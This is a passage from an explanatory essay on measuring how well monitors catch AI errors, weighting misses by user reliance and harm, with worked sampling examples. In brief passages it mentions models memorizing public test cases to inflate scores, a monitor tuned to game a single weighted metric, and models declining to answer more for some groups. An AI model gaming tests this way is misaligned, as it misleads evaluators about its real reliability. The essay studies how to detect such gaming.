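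Records of checking are easier to collect in ordinary use, because a company doesn't need to know which answers were wrong to count how often people open a source, run a test or ask a follow-up question. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little checking combined with high reliance may be a warning sign even when other measures look fine. But these records can miss a hunter who looks up the regulations on another device, and can count someone who opens a source and closes it at once as having checked.

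A third approach measures how much of the AI's output people adopt. For numerical answers, researchers use "weight of advice", the fraction of the distance between a person's first guess and the AI's answer that the person moves. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI answer 200 and settles on 180 has a weight of advice of 0.8.

Reliance on a long answer can't be measured from a single decision, because a person may accept an argument but reject its conclusion, or keep three paragraphs and rewrite the fourth. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much people change a text between draft and final version, and tracking the AI's influence across a whole conversation. For advice and plans, they recommend looking at the outcome days or weeks later. Adoption alone can also overstate reliance, because someone who copies an answer may have checked it first.

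An evaluator could combine these methods by using records from all users to compare groups and running a smaller experiment with planted errors to estimate how often people in each group act on a wrong answer.

### Finding enough errors

If an AI system is wrong 1% of the time, experts who label 10,000 of its answers will find only about 100 errors. An estimated miss rate of 50% would then have a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 5 percentage points. Weighting by reliance can make the estimate much less precise, because a few errors may carry most of the weight.

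Suppose that people act on 90% of wrong answers in a group that makes up a tenth of use, and on 10% of wrong answers elsewhere. If both groups have a 1% error rate, a random sample of 10,000 answers will contain about 10 errors from the high-reliance group and 90 others. Those 10 errors carry half of the total weight. The precision of a weighted result depends on the effective number of errors:

effective number = (Σ weight)² / Σ weight²

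The random sample gives only as much precision as 36 equally weighted errors. To match the precision of 100, the evaluator would have to label about 28,000 answers. The evaluator could improve precision with less labeling by taking 5,000 answers from each group and then adjusting the weights. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points, assuming the monitor misses half of the errors in each group.

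| Answers labeled | Errors found | Standard error, weighted by use | Standard error, weighted by use and reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 high-reliance, 9,000 other | 10 + 90 | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| 5,000 from each group | 50 + 50 | 6.4 | 5.0 |

To estimate the miss rate in ordinary use from the second sample, the evaluator gives each high-reliance error a weight of 0.2, because the sample contains five times as many as a random one would. Every other error gets a weight of 1.8. These unequal weights make the estimate less precise, with an effective sample size of 61 errors instead of 100.

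Oversampling is not always worthwhile. In the example with Monitors A and B, familiar questions already make up 80% of the answers, which is close to the best split for estimating either monitor's reliance-weighted miss rate. Labeling a larger share of them would leave too few errors from the unfamiliar group.

The adjustment works only if the evaluator knows each answer's chance of selection and every kind of answer has some chance of being selected. Labeling only the answers that a second monitor flagged would leave out every error that both monitors miss. Unadjusted results can also mislead. In the final test set of the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people's expectations changed for 43% of the question pairs, but the share was that high only because the researchers had oversampled such pairs.

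Repeated versions of the same case also add less information than they seem to. In NOHARM, a system's results on different versions of a case correlate at 0.5 to 0.85. By the formula that Kohli applied to panels of judges, 11 versions of a case provide about as much information as 1.2 to 1.8 independent cases. Wu and colleagues allow for this by calculating margins of error with the case, not the version, as the unit.

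### Objections to weighting

Publishing a score can change how much people rely on a model's answers, which the weights were meant to reflect. Vafa and colleagues' deployment distribution allows for this because it changes with the model. If Monitor B's good results led people to rely on unfamiliar answers as much as familiar ones, they would act on 36 missed errors instead of 24, and the predicted harm would be much too low.

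The comparison between the monitors would hold up better. With the same change in reliance, people would also act on 36 of Monitor A's missed errors, so the two monitors would be equal. Monitor B does better whenever people rely more on familiar answers, whatever the exact figures. An evaluator can test how far reliance would have to shift to change a ranking, and measure reliance again after launch.

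Disagreement about harm is a harder problem. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and come mainly from specialists at academic medical centers. They chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because the ranking of systems was stable around those values, but that stability doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

An unweighted test also makes a judgment about harm, because it treats a wrong film time and a missed heart attack as equally harmful. It is better to report the weight at which the ranking changes. People may never agree on how much worse an unfamiliar error is than a familiar one, but they may agree that it is less than 2.25 times as bad, which is enough to prefer Monitor B.

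Weighting by use can hide failures in small groups. If a group accounts for one in 1,000 errors, missing all of them adds only 0.1 percentage points to a monitor's use-weighted miss rate. Giving possible disasters more weight would help, but the total might then depend mostly on a guess about how bad the disaster would be. Testing such cases separately and setting a minimum standard for them is safer. Even then, a monitor that catches all 300 of 300 independent test cases could have a miss rate of up to about 1%.

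Weighting by reliance can also be unfair. If an AI system serves speakers of a minority language badly, they may learn to check its answers. The system's errors in that language would then count for less, and the developer would have less reason to fix them. Penalties for wrong answers could also be unfair, because a model might decline to answer more often for some groups than for others. Ravikumar recommends reporting how often the model declines for each group and how accurate its attempted answers are, using questions of similar difficulty. This would help distinguish justified caution from unequal treatment.

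Developers can also optimize for any single number. Suppose Monitor C misses 10% of familiar errors and 80% of unfamiliar ones. Its reliance-weighted miss rate is 38%, slightly better than Monitor B's 40%, even though it misses 52 out of 100 errors and Monitor B misses 40. If reliance on unfamiliar answers later rose from 40% to 60%, people would act on 32 of the errors Monitor C missed, compared with 29 for Monitor B.

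Keeping some questions private guards against a different kind of optimization, memorizing the test. Wu and colleagues trained one model on the public NOHARM cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so the researchers could detect this kind of cheating, and they found no sign of it in the systems they evaluated. In Artificial Analysis's results, public and private scores differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models. But private questions would not expose Monitor C, because it does catch more of the errors with the highest weights.

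### Results by group

Publishing the results for each group would expose it. A useful report would give each group's number of errors tested, miss rate and estimated reliance, as well as the weights used to calculate any total. Readers who disagreed with the weights could then calculate their own total.

Results by group can also reveal a difference that the total is too imprecise to show. Suppose an evaluator tests Monitors A and B on separate samples, each with 40 familiar and 60 unfamiliar errors. The expected difference in their reliance-weighted miss rates is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. On familiar questions alone, the expected difference is 30 points, with a standard error of about 11, which is much stronger evidence that the monitors differ.

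The results should include the actual rates. Artificial Analysis reports AA-Omniscience scores by subject, but the colors in its chart show how each model compares with the best and worst in that subject. The colors help a lawyer choose a model for legal questions, but they don't show whether models in general are less reliable on law than on software.

Splitting the data too finely can make a monitor look unusually weak in some groups by chance. If an evaluator divides 100 errors into 20 groups of five, a monitor that misses 40% of every kind of error will, on average, miss at least four of the five errors in one or two groups. The evaluator should choose a few groups before seeing the results, based on how people use the system and where a missed error would do the most harm.
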